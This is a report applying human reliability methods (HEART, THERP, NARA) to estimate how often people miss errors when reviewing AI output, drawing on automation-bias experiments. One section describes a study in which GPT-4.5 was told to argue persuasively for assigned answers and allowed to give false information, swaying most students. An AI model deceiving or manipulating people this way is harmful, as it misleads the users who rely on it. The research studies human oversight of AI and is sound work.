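Type H applies when a person has to respond correctly to a command and a supervisory system is "providing accurate interpretation" of the situation. It doesn't cover checking AI output that may be wrong. It can look like the natural choice for human oversight of AI because no other type mentions an automated system. It also has the lowest value, 2 failures in 100,000.

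The miss probability applies when the output is wrong, so type H cannot describe a missed error. In the event tree for a review, type H belongs on the branch where the output is right, and it would describe something like a reviewer failing to act on a correct answer.

Using HEART's 0.00002 as the probability that a reviewer misses a wrong output gives implausibly low estimates. If an AI system is wrong in 5 outputs out of 100, the analyst would predict that people act on a wrong output once in every million outputs (0.05 × 0.00002). If reviewers actually miss one error in five, the rate is one in 100, which is 10,000 times higher.

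Type H does not fit this task even if the system is accurate 95 times out of 100. A checker can miss errors only in the five wrong outputs, and those do not fit the description of type H, however rare they are.

Type H could be legitimate if a second automated system checked the first one's output. Suppose the second system correctly flags 90% of the errors. Responding to those flags might be a type H task if each flag amounts to a command, such as an instruction to reject the output. The other 10% need a different type. If type D is used for those, the overall miss probability is 0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.009, nearly all of it from the unflagged errors. Even this may be too low, because reviewers who get used to the flags may stop checking unflagged output.

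### The formula and a worked example

To adjust the nominal value, the analyst expresses how far each error-producing condition applies as a proportion from 0 to 1. The formula is:

**HEP = nominal value × the product, over all the conditions, of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]**

If a condition is absent, its proportion is 0 and its factor is 1, so it doesn't change the error probability. If it is fully present, its factor equals its multiplier. If the calculated probability is above 1, the analyst reduces it to 1.

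Accounts of HEART differ on which conditions the nominal value assumes. HSE describes it as the error rate in perfect conditions and says real conditions make errors more likely. Sandom and Harvey say it applies with average training, equipment and procedures. On their reading, the nominal value already includes ordinary time pressure, so an analyst who adds that pressure as a condition counts it twice.

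For a reviewer of contract summaries, two conditions seem relevant:

- *A mismatch between perceived and real risk*, with a maximum multiplier of 4. She thinks that errors in the summaries are less serious than they are. At a proportion of 0.5, the factor is (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5.
- *No diversity of information for checking whether something is true*, with a maximum multiplier of 2.5. For most points she has only the summary to go by. At a proportion of 0.6, the factor is (2.5 − 1) × 0.6 + 1 = 1.9.

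Together they multiply the nominal value by 4.75 (2.5 × 1.9). The result for each task type is:

| Task type | Nominal value | After both conditions | Bounds after both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, complex | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1 |
| D, simple but rapid or inattentive | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.62 |
| E, routine and practised | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.033 to 0.21 |
| F, following procedures | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.033 |
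| H, accurate automated supervisor | 0.00002 | 0.000095 | 0.00003 to 0.004 |

The choice of task type affects the result far more here than the conditions do. The combined factor for the conditions stays between 1 and 10, whatever the analyst chooses for the two proportions. Moving from type D to type F divides the result by 30, and moving from D to H divides it by 4,500. If she rules out F and H for the reasons above, the remaining range, from E to C, spans a factor of eight, and her judgement of the conditions matters about as much as her choice of type.

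The result depends heavily on how many conditions the analyst includes, and a longer list can affect it more than the task type does. Sandom and Harvey give the example of a chemical plant operator who has to isolate a bypass, a type F task with a starting probability of 0.003. The operator is inexperienced, has to close the valves in the opposite way to the one he is used to, is unaware of the hazards, works where production comes before safety, and has low morale. The five factors multiply to about 90 and raise the probability to 0.27. An HSE calculation with the same task type and the same proportions for the first three conditions gives 0.11.

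As a remedy, Sandom and Harvey suggest starting with the 17 strongest conditions and using the weaker ones only after this screening. The condition on diverse information is one of the weaker ones, so an analyst who stops after the first 17 would leave it out and get 0.23 from type D instead of 0.43. Yet a lack of independent information is one of the main weaknesses in much review of AI output.

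The formula can also help decide what to improve. If the reviewer had a separate source for every point and used it, that condition's factor would fall from 1.9 to 1 and the type D result from 0.43 to 0.23. If she had an accurate idea of the risk instead, the result would fall to 0.17. These estimates assume that the two conditions act separately, and here they may not. A reviewer who thinks the risk is low may not read the contract even when it is on her screen, so giving her the source may help less than the formula predicts. Sandom and Harvey point out that the experiments behind the multipliers usually changed one condition at a time, in tasks simpler than most real work.

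### Conditions that seem to describe a checker

One of HEART's error-producing conditions is "little or no independent checking or testing of output", with a maximum multiplier of 3. This multiplier applies to the person whose work goes unchecked, not to the checker. For example, a technician whose work nobody tests is up to three times as likely to leave an error in it.

In a review of AI output, the unchecked work would be the AI system's, so multiplying the reviewer's miss probability by 3 makes sense only if the concern is that nobody checks the reviewer.

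The multiplier gives a rough idea of how effective a check is under HEART. If errors are at most three times as common without checking, checking removes at most two thirds of them, and the checker misses at least one in three. THERP's 0.10 would correspond to a multiplier of 10. The comparison is loose because "little" checking is more than none, and people may work differently when they know that nobody will check. Even so, an analyst can't use this condition to argue for a miss probability below 0.10.

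HEART has no condition for an instrument that is wrong without anyone suspecting it, although the errors that matter most in a review come from systems that people trust. The closest condition is the mismatch between perceived and real risk. Another condition, *unreliable instrumentation*, has a multiplier of only 1.6 and describes instruments that are unreliable enough for people to notice.

HEART's largest multiplier, 17, is for unfamiliarity with a situation that is potentially important but occurs infrequently or is new. A wrong output from a good AI system is both infrequent and potentially important, so an analyst could reasonably apply this multiplier. At a proportion of 0.5 the factor is 9, which raises the error probability for type E from 0.02 to 0.18. The proportion should be much smaller if the reviewers have practised on many examples of the system's errors. HEART's wording allows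 either interpretation, and the resulting values are very different.

A *shortage of time* for detecting and correcting errors has a multiplier of 11, which at full effect raises the type E error probability to 0.22. Applying it to type D would count the same hurry twice, because that type's description already says that the person works rapidly or pays scant attention.

### How later research changed HEART

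HEART's developers have compared the method with newer research. Bell and Williams examined some 25,000 papers and abstracts for evidence on the error-producing conditions. Only 180 papers met their criteria, which were at least 10 people in each experimental condition, participants representative of the working population, and usable data on errors.

They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two:

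| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings | 1.2 | 3 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Lost sleep, for every 24 hours | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Team members beyond those the task needs, for each person | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Age, for every ten years between 25 and 85 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Distraction or interruption | – | 4 |
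| Time of day, from the best hour to the worst | – | 2.4 |

The conditions on perceived risk, independent checking and diverse information are among the 32 that did not change. This does not necessarily mean that new data supported them, because Bell and Williams also kept a condition if they found no new information to challenge it. For example, the multiplier for conflict between short-term and long-term objectives stays at 2.5, although they note that nobody has yet studied this conflict systematically. Where they did have data, they estimated the worst case from how the results clustered and used expert judgement for the outliers.

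Distraction is probably the most useful factor to add for a reviewer of AI output. For someone who answers messages between documents, the factor could be up to 4, which would raise the type E error probability from 0.02 to as much as 0.08.

Under THERP's rule, a second checker halves the residual risk, whereas HEART's condition on extra team members raises the probability of error by up to 20% for each person the task does not need. The revision of this condition is based on one new study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another person was present. That situation is very different from two people reading the same document, and HEART has no rule for deciding whether a second reviewer is unnecessary.

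A companion review of the generic task types screened about 35,000 papers and found 175 usable sources of data. In most cases the data agreed with the original descriptions, values and limits, and the spread of the error probabilities was about right. The main gaps were at the low and high ends of the scale. Types G and H are at the low end, so their values have less support than those of the types in the middle, even for tasks that match their descriptions.

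### What NARA adds

EDF's British nuclear company replaced HEART with Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a version made for nuclear plants. *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015), an evaluation by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, describes how NARA differs from HEART and where NARA's evidence is weak. About two thirds of the data points behind NARA's task values come from the nuclear industry, and the technical documentation identifies each one. In this respect NARA has a better foundation than THERP, most of whose values are extrapolations.

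NARA's 18 error-producing conditions include time pressure, a low signal-to-noise ratio and boredom, all of which could apply to someone looking for rare errors in a long series of outputs. None concerns independent checking, diverse information or a mismatch between perceived and real risk, so an analyst couldn't repeat the worked example above with NARA. Three of NARA's task types cover errors of thinking, such as a wrong diagnosis.

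NEA does not report the values for any task, including checking. The 367-page document that derives them belongs to EDF and is not public. Analysts outside EDF therefore can't trace a NARA value for checking back to the data, and should not base a claim about AI review on that value alone.

NEA also found that nobody had compared NARA's results with observed error rates, or tested whether two analysts using it would agree. Six specialists had reviewed NARA, and their comments led to changes. The developers had written a module for errors of commission, which in HRA means actions wrongly performed, but they considered it tentative and left it out.

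### Adding dependence to a HEART value

Neither HEART nor NARA has its own procedure for dependence. HEART's condition on diverse information covers part of it, but multiplies the nominal value by at most 2.5, which would raise 0.003 only to 0.0075. With THERP's equations, the result is at least about 0.14 even at moderate dependence.

An analyst can combine the two methods, and there is a precedent for doing so. NARA's developer told NEA that its guidance refers users to the THERP dependence model. The table below uses the HEART value, with the factor of 2.5 for perceived risk, as the probability without dependence, then applies the THERP equations. It leaves out the condition on diverse information because including it would count the reviewer's reliance on the AI system twice.

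| Task type | HEART value, with perceived risk only | Moderate dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| F | 0.0075 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Before the adjustment, type E gives almost seven times the value of type F. At moderate dependence the difference is about a quarter, and at high dependence it nearly disappears. An analyst who accepts that reviewers rely this much on the system's answer therefore lowers the estimate very little by arguing for a task type with a lower nominal value.

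## How often did people miss or follow an automated aid's errors in simulator experiments?

In the main simulator experiments, people with a mostly reliable automated aid failed to catch between 12% and 65% of its errors. In the experiments that included a comparison group without the aid, that group failed on only 3% to 7% of the same events. The experimenters built a known number of errors into the aid, so these are seeded-error tests and their rates are miss probabilities. Later experiments have used much the same method with AI advice.

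Most of the figures come from two sources. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with and without an aid, and a second experiment with two-person crews. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system.

| Experiment | Participants | Aid errors each person or crew faced | Missed or followed | Without the aid |
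|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight task | 80 students, half with the aid | 6 events not flagged | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| | | 6 wrong directives | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | not possible |
| Skitka, crews | 144 students: 48 alone, 48 pairs | 6 events not flagged | 1.85 of 6 (31%) | no such group |
| | | 6 wrong directives | 3.25 of 6 (54%) | no such group |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 56 students, 42 with an aid | 1 wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 people (43%) | 1 of 14 people (7%) |
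| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 students, all with an aid | 1 wrong diagnosis at the end of the session | 11 of 88 people (12.5%) | no such group |

### The flight task

Participants gave most of their attention to using a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target. They also had to watch a map and press one of two buttons whenever their aircraft passed a marked point. Four gauges drifted up and down beside the map. If one entered a red zone, participants had to press its button, and if three did at once, they had to press a reset button. In the aided group, an automated monitor announced these events and told participants what to do.

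Each person faced 100 events in eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds, or about one every 40 seconds. The monitor handled 88 of them correctly. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Skitka told the aided participants that the monitor could fail in both ways and that the on-screen gauges and map were always right, so they had the information they needed to catch an error.

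The scoring rules differed for the two kinds of error:

- An omission error was a complete lack of response to an event that the monitor had not announced. Pressing the wrong button did not count as an omission, because it showed that the person had noticed something. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds, so participants had only that long to react.
- A commission error was any response that matched a wrong directive. Participants without the monitor received no directives, so they could not make this error and there is no baseline for it.

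Participants varied widely around these averages. Of the 39 aided participants in the analysis of commission errors, nine followed all six wrong directives, nine followed five, and only three followed one or none. Few participants would have had exactly the group's miss probability of 0.65.

On average, participants thought the monitor announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce, so overestimating its reliability does not explain the errors. The errors were more closely related to how far participants felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

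Unaided participants made omission errors on only 3% of the six critical events, but they failed to give the correct response on 18% of the 88 events that the monitor handled correctly for the other group. Those 88 events required the right button, whereas pressing any button avoided an omission error on the critical six. The six may also have been easier than average. The fourteenfold difference between 41% and 3% may therefore exaggerate the effect of the aid, but the scoring rule did not inflate the 41%, because a stricter rule could only have raised it.

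### Two different figures of 65%

Skitka writes in the discussion that aided participants were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events. That would mean a miss probability of 35%, not 41%.

The other totals show that the figure of 2.44 missed events is right and the 65% accuracy figure is wrong. Aided participants gave 83.03 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events. If they missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, they responded to 3.56, and if they followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives, they avoided 2.08. The sum (83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08) is 88.67, which is the overall score Skitka reports. With 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, the total would have been 89.01.

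The published version of the experiment also supports the higher miss rate. In its results, as reported by the industry news outlet Aviation Today, participants missed 41% of unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and made errors on 65% of false prompts. The 65% in the NASA report is therefore probably the commission error rate, copied by mistake into a sentence about accuracy on the unannounced events.

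In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants with automation gave more correct responses over all 100 events than those without it (88.67 against 83.68). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick say in the abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the unannounced events.

### Why the aided group still scored higher overall

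The aid was right on 88 events and wrong on 12. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the events where it was wrong.

Aided participants missed 6.36 of the aid's 12 errors (2.44 + 3.92), a miss probability of 53%. The aid erred in 12% of events, so its errors got through in about 6% of all events (0.12 × 0.53). The overall accuracy of 89% does not show that participants caught fewer than half of the aid's errors.

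Someone who obeyed every directive and did nothing else would have scored 88, and the aided participants scored 88.67. They corrected 5.64 of the aid's errors but failed on 4.97 of the events it had handled correctly, so their own errors cancelled almost all of the gain from checking. This case needs the additional term in the event-tree formula, which accounts for people who turn a right output into a wrong one.

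The unaided group's total implies that it received full marks on the six events with wrong directives, perhaps because people without a directive did nothing. If every rate stayed the same, the aided group would lose its advantage once the aid was wrong on about one event in five. In practice, people would probably trust such an aid less and check it more. The calculation also treats all events as equally serious, which would be wrong for an aid that failed mostly in emergencies.

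### Did a second person help?

The crew experiment used the same task, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display while also working through 75 multiplication problems. Every crew had an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone in either kind of error. If each person in a pair had independently missed 31% of unannounced events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time.

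An experiment that is too small can also produce a result like this. Skitka gives only the average for all crews, 1.85 omission errors with a standard deviation of 1.81, but that is enough for a rough test. If pairs had missed half as many events as people working alone, as THERP's 0.5 for a second checker predicts, the groups would have differed by about 1.2 events. That is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so the experiment would probably have detected it. It could easily have failed to detect a reduction of a quarter.

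Both people watched the same display at the same time, under the same time pressure, and the co-pilot had other work to do. A colleague who rereads a contract later has a better chance of catching an error. Social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group, may explain the result. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people looking for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

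The same experiment tested three forms of training, with these results for the six wrong directives:

| Training | Wrong directives followed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned that they *could* verify directives | 3.84 | 64% |
| Participants learned that they *must* verify directives | 3.31 | 55% |
| Participants also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 | 43% |

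Only the last form of training made a statistically significant difference. Showing half of the crews the word "Verify" with every directive had no detectable effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors. A safety procedure that only instructs people to verify an AI system's output resembles the second row, and the experiment gives little reason to lower the miss probability for it.

### Professional pilots

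Professionals might take more care than students, who have little at stake in a laboratory. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system gave a false engine fire alert. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all of the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

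The pilots knew the right rule and did not apply it. Their behaviour is hard to turn into a probability, because each pilot faced only one false fire alert, and Aviation Today does not report how many pilots took part or mention any comparison without the aid. An engine fire is also an unusual case, because a pilot who waits for confirmation of a real fire could lose the aircraft. The result shows that professional experience doesn't prevent commission errors, but it is a poor basis for a general miss probability near 1.

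In a separate study, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. Aviation Today presents this as another example of automation leading crews into error, but doesn't give the number of crews. If that reading is right, automation tripled the error rate, from a baseline much higher than the 3% in the students' task.

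The form of the advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two automated aids for handling in-flight icing. One aid only identified where the ice was, while the other also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots did better than unaided pilots when the information was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance more with the aid that made recommendations.

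### Did people look before they followed the aid?

People may make a commission error because they don't look at the other information, or because they look at it and decide that the machine is more likely to be right.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined receiving a flight computer's instruction to shut down one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they usually followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the flight task came from failing to check the gauges. But the written scenario gave students the information from both sources, so they did not have to notice the conflict themselves.

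Manzey and colleagues recorded what people looked at. Their participants supervised the oxygen, pressure and other conditions of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault and order a repair. The simulation hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, then displayed it for 10 seconds, so the researchers could tell from the log whether someone had opened every reading needed to test the aid's diagnosis before acting on it.

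In the first experiment, 42 participants worked with one of three versions of an aid, which differed in how much of the repair work they took over, and 14 worked without an aid. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Participants had received several hours of training, including an explicit warning to check each diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 ordered the wrong repair. The error rate did not differ significantly between the versions.

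Only one of the 14 unaided participants misdiagnosed the same fault, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well below 1% to about a third. The aided group's rate of 43% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 59%.

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had not finished checking. Those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if they had noticed a conflict and stopped to think, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

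The second experiment tested the idea by stopping the simulation immediately after the wrong diagnosis and asking participants what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 had followed the aid. Six of them had not checked everything, while the other five had. Four of those five could not correctly report the readings they had opened, and three of the four remembered a normal value that would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. Only one person had understood the contradictory information and followed the aid anyway.

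Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had carried out the full check, so in the THERP terms used above, most of these errors were failures of a completed check rather than skipped checks. A log showing that a reviewer opened the contract before approving an AI-written summary is therefore weak evidence that she would have noticed a wrong notice period. On ordinary faults in the first experiment, aided participants opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, but that figure is a very poor estimate of the share of errors they would catch.

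### How much the rate varied between experiments

The rate of commission errors was much lower in the second process-control experiment than in the first, partly because half of the participants had already received one wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of their session. When the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 people followed it (5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who were seeing a wrong diagnosis for the first time (20%). The difference was statistically significant, but because the 5% rate is based on only two errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

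The number of correct diagnoses the aid gave before a wrong one made no clear difference to how many people followed the error. Six of 44 people followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. This is weak evidence about complacency in the workplace, since Manzey and colleagues point out that it develops there over months or years.

Even among people meeting their first failure, the rate varied from 43% in one experiment to 20% in the other, and two earlier studies by members of the same group found 21% and 75%. The highest value is nearly four times the lowest, so an analyst's estimate of the miss probability for a diagnostic aid would depend heavily on which study they used. The unstable rate also complicates seeded-error tests of AI review, because reviewers who learn that they missed a planted error may check more carefully afterwards. Their later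 results could then understate the miss probability of colleagues who have never seen the system fail.

The kind of error an aid usually makes also affects how people use it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 participants monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. They measured compliance, which normally means acting when an aid raises an alert, and reliance, which normally means not acting when it is silent. People complied more with the aid that tended to miss conflicts and relied more on the one that tended to raise false alarms.

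Neither measure is a miss probability, because people also comply with an aid's correct alerts and rely on it when it is correctly silent. But the pattern suggests that people will follow an aid's false alarms if it raises few of them, and will be less prepared for its misses if it rarely misses anything. In Skitka's flight task, the two kinds of aid error were equally common. An AI system that seldom states anything false but often leaves things out could therefore lead the same reviewers to make a different balance of commission and omission errors.

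## How often do reviewers accept wrong output from AI systems?

In recent experiments, people usually accepted more than half of the wrong answers an AI system gave them. Users of a faulty chatbot followed about 80% of the wrong answers they looked up, and participants in a 2026 experiment followed 61% of an AI system's wrong recommendations. Radiologists in a 2023 experiment misrated 55% to 80% of the mammograms for which the AI suggestion was wrong. Most of these people were solving a problem and received the AI system's answer as advice. People whose job was to correct a machine's draft did much better, leaving a clinically significant error in about one in eight of the faulty notes.

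The students in the simulated flight task, who missed 41% of unannounced events and followed 65% of wrong directives, had to track a moving target at the same time. Divided attention is a less likely explanation for the newer results, because most participants in those studies had only one task. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading a computer-interpreted electrocardiogram (ECG).

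### Which results are miss probabilities?

Researchers measure reliance on AI in several ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes three:

- the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI system's;
- the weight of advice, which is how far they move an estimate towards the AI system's;
- joint accuracy, which is how often the person and the AI system together reach the right answer.

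Researchers can estimate the miss probability from a switch fraction if they calculate it only for wrong advice, but they can't estimate it from joint accuracy, which has the same problem as any other overall accuracy figure.

Some of the lowest figures in medicine count only cases in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after receiving automated guidance. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on nuclear safety review, reports that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. This measure isn't limited to cases where the guidance was wrong, and it leaves out clinicians who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong. An analyst who used 6% as the probability that a reviewer misses an error could therefore be using a value several times too low.

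### People who consult a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved problems from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose intuitive answer is often wrong. Some worked alone, while others could open an AI chatbot but were free to ignore it or reject its answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others.

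In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered about 46% of the problems correctly. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that those with access answered 71% correctly when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong. The drop from 46% to 31% measures lost accuracy, not the rate at which people missed the chatbot's errors. Shaw told PsyPost that participants opened the chat on more than half of the trials and, when they did, followed about 80% of its wrong answers and over 90% of its right ones.

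These figures are consistent with each other. Suppose people opened the chat on 58% of the problems where it was wrong, followed it 80% of the time they opened it, and answered correctly when they didn't follow it. If those who left it closed matched the 46% accuracy of people without a chatbot, overall accuracy would be 31% (0.58 × 0.20 + 0.42 × 0.46). The fall of 15 percentage points looks modest mainly because many participants never saw the wrong answer, and because people often failed these puzzles without help.

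The 80% figure is the more relevant one for reviewing AI output, since a reviewer always has the output in front of her, but it may be too high. Participants chose when to open the chat, and they may have done so on the problems they found hardest. Many of those who followed a wrong answer would also have failed alone, since people without the chatbot failed on 54% of the problems. A reviewer who knows the subject is less likely to fail without help.

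In the second experiment, participants worked under time pressure. In the third, they earned money for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. Performance changed, but a faulty chatbot still reduced accuracy in both. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that across the three experiments participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%. The other 7% were probably wrong answers that differed from the chatbot's.

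Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after it had misled them. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore give an organisation little warning of the errors they had missed.

### Rejecting more advice is not the same as catching more errors

A reviewer can lower her miss probability by distrusting everything, like the suspicious reviewer C in the invented example at the start. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides an experimental case. The AI system was right on 75% of the trials and wrong on 25%, and the researchers varied how the interface presented its advice. The figures for two of the conditions, with those for the whole experiment, are:

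| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| C4 | 77.4% | 64.6% |
| All conditions | 72% | 61% |

Participants in C1 accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those in C4, but they also accepted fewer right ones. The acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations differed by about 12 percentage points in C1 and 13 in C4, so both groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Richer interfaces made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

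Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, their accuracy would have been 64% (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), 11 percentage points lower than if they had accepted all the advice. The event-tree formula needs its additional term here, as it did for the simulated flight task. A safety case based only on the miss probability would include the 39% of errors that participants caught but leave out the larger number that they introduced.

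### An assistant that argues for the wrong answer

Unlike a warning light, a language model can defend a wrong answer when someone questions it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much difference this makes. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to give false information.

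The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct, and they were instructed to think critically. After each conversation, they answered the question again and then learned the right answer.

In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's first answer. Of the students whose first answer was right, 82% changed it, compared with 76% of those whose first answer was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

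Overall accuracy on this question fell only slightly, from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, because about as many students abandoned right answers as abandoned wrong ones.

The 82% needs a large qualification because Jones and colleagues chose questions on which the students were easy to sway. For the last conversation, they used the answer each student was least confident in, taken from either her correct answers or her incorrect ones. Average confidence was only 21% on a scale from 0 to 100, so many students might have changed their answers without hearing any argument. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about 40%, using the formula (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is the student's confidence. The observed rate is about twice that, and they treat their results as an upper estimate of AI persuasion.

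Students were also easy to persuade when they felt confident. Their confidence in the answers discussed in the first four conversations averaged 91%. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, 61% of the students who were given a false argument gave up a right answer.

A common proposal for reducing dependence is to have reviewers work out their own answer before they see the AI system's, as every student in this study had done. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without checking available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A chatbot user who copies an answer without attempting the puzzle resembles the weak form. A student who gives up her own correct answer for the chatbot's is closer to the strong form, although her evidence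 may have been only a hunch. Working independently first should help more against the weak form, and it will probably help most if the reviewer writes down a source or calculation as well as an answer.

### Did people learn to distrust a bad assistant?

In a study by Jones and colleagues, an assistant was right in all of the first four conversations for one group of students, in half of them for a second group, and in none for a third. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued for a falsehood and persuaded 96% of the first group (23 of 24) and 71% of the second (15 of 21). The groups were small, so neither percentage is precise.

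The assistant that was always wrong gradually lost influence over the first four conversations. Among students who disagreed with it, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, after they had learned three times that it was wrong. The share rose to 61% in the fifth, where the students were less confident. The 56% and 35% cover only false arguments, but the assistant argued for the right answer in some of the fifth conversations, so the 61% is not a miss rate.

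Students recognized that this assistant was unreliable and rated it 5.6 out of 7 for how often it was wrong, but they could not tell whether its errors were accidental or it had been instructed to mislead them.

This learning depended on being told the right answer. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people given this feedback adopted a helpful assistant's answers 67% of the time and an unhelpful assistant's answers 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These rates, too, may include last conversations in which the unhelpful assistant was right, so the 21% cannot be treated as the probability of missing a wrong answer. The lower rate with feedback still suggests that people can become much harder to mislead when they find out quickly that a system is wrong.

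Most reviewers don't find out quickly that they have accepted wrong output. A lawyer who approves a wrong notice period may learn of it years later, or never. Seeded-error tests could provide this feedback if the organisation tells reviewers which planted errors they missed. The simulator experiment in which people became more careful after a first failure supports this. The 2026 experiments add evidence that experience with a bad assistant may do little good without this feedback.

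In the fourth experiment, participants adopted language models' answers 83% of the time and other people's answers 65% of the time. Both rates include correct answers, so they measure trust rather than missed errors. They still give a further reason for caution about applying THERP's dependence rules to AI output. If reviewers defer more to a language model than to a colleague, a dependence level chosen by analogy with two people will be too low.

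### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Doctors can use their professional knowledge to judge whether an answer is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* presents the results. The 44 participants, all registered to practise in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

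Physicians in the group with planted errors gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). Blinded reviewers using a rubric also scored their diagnostic reasoning lower, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%.

These are falls in accuracy, not miss rates, and they probably understate how often physicians who read a wrong recommendation followed it. The averages include three cases with sound advice. They also include physicians who didn't look at the advice, since doing so was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians in the first group got about 38% of the altered cases wrong. The trial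 had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

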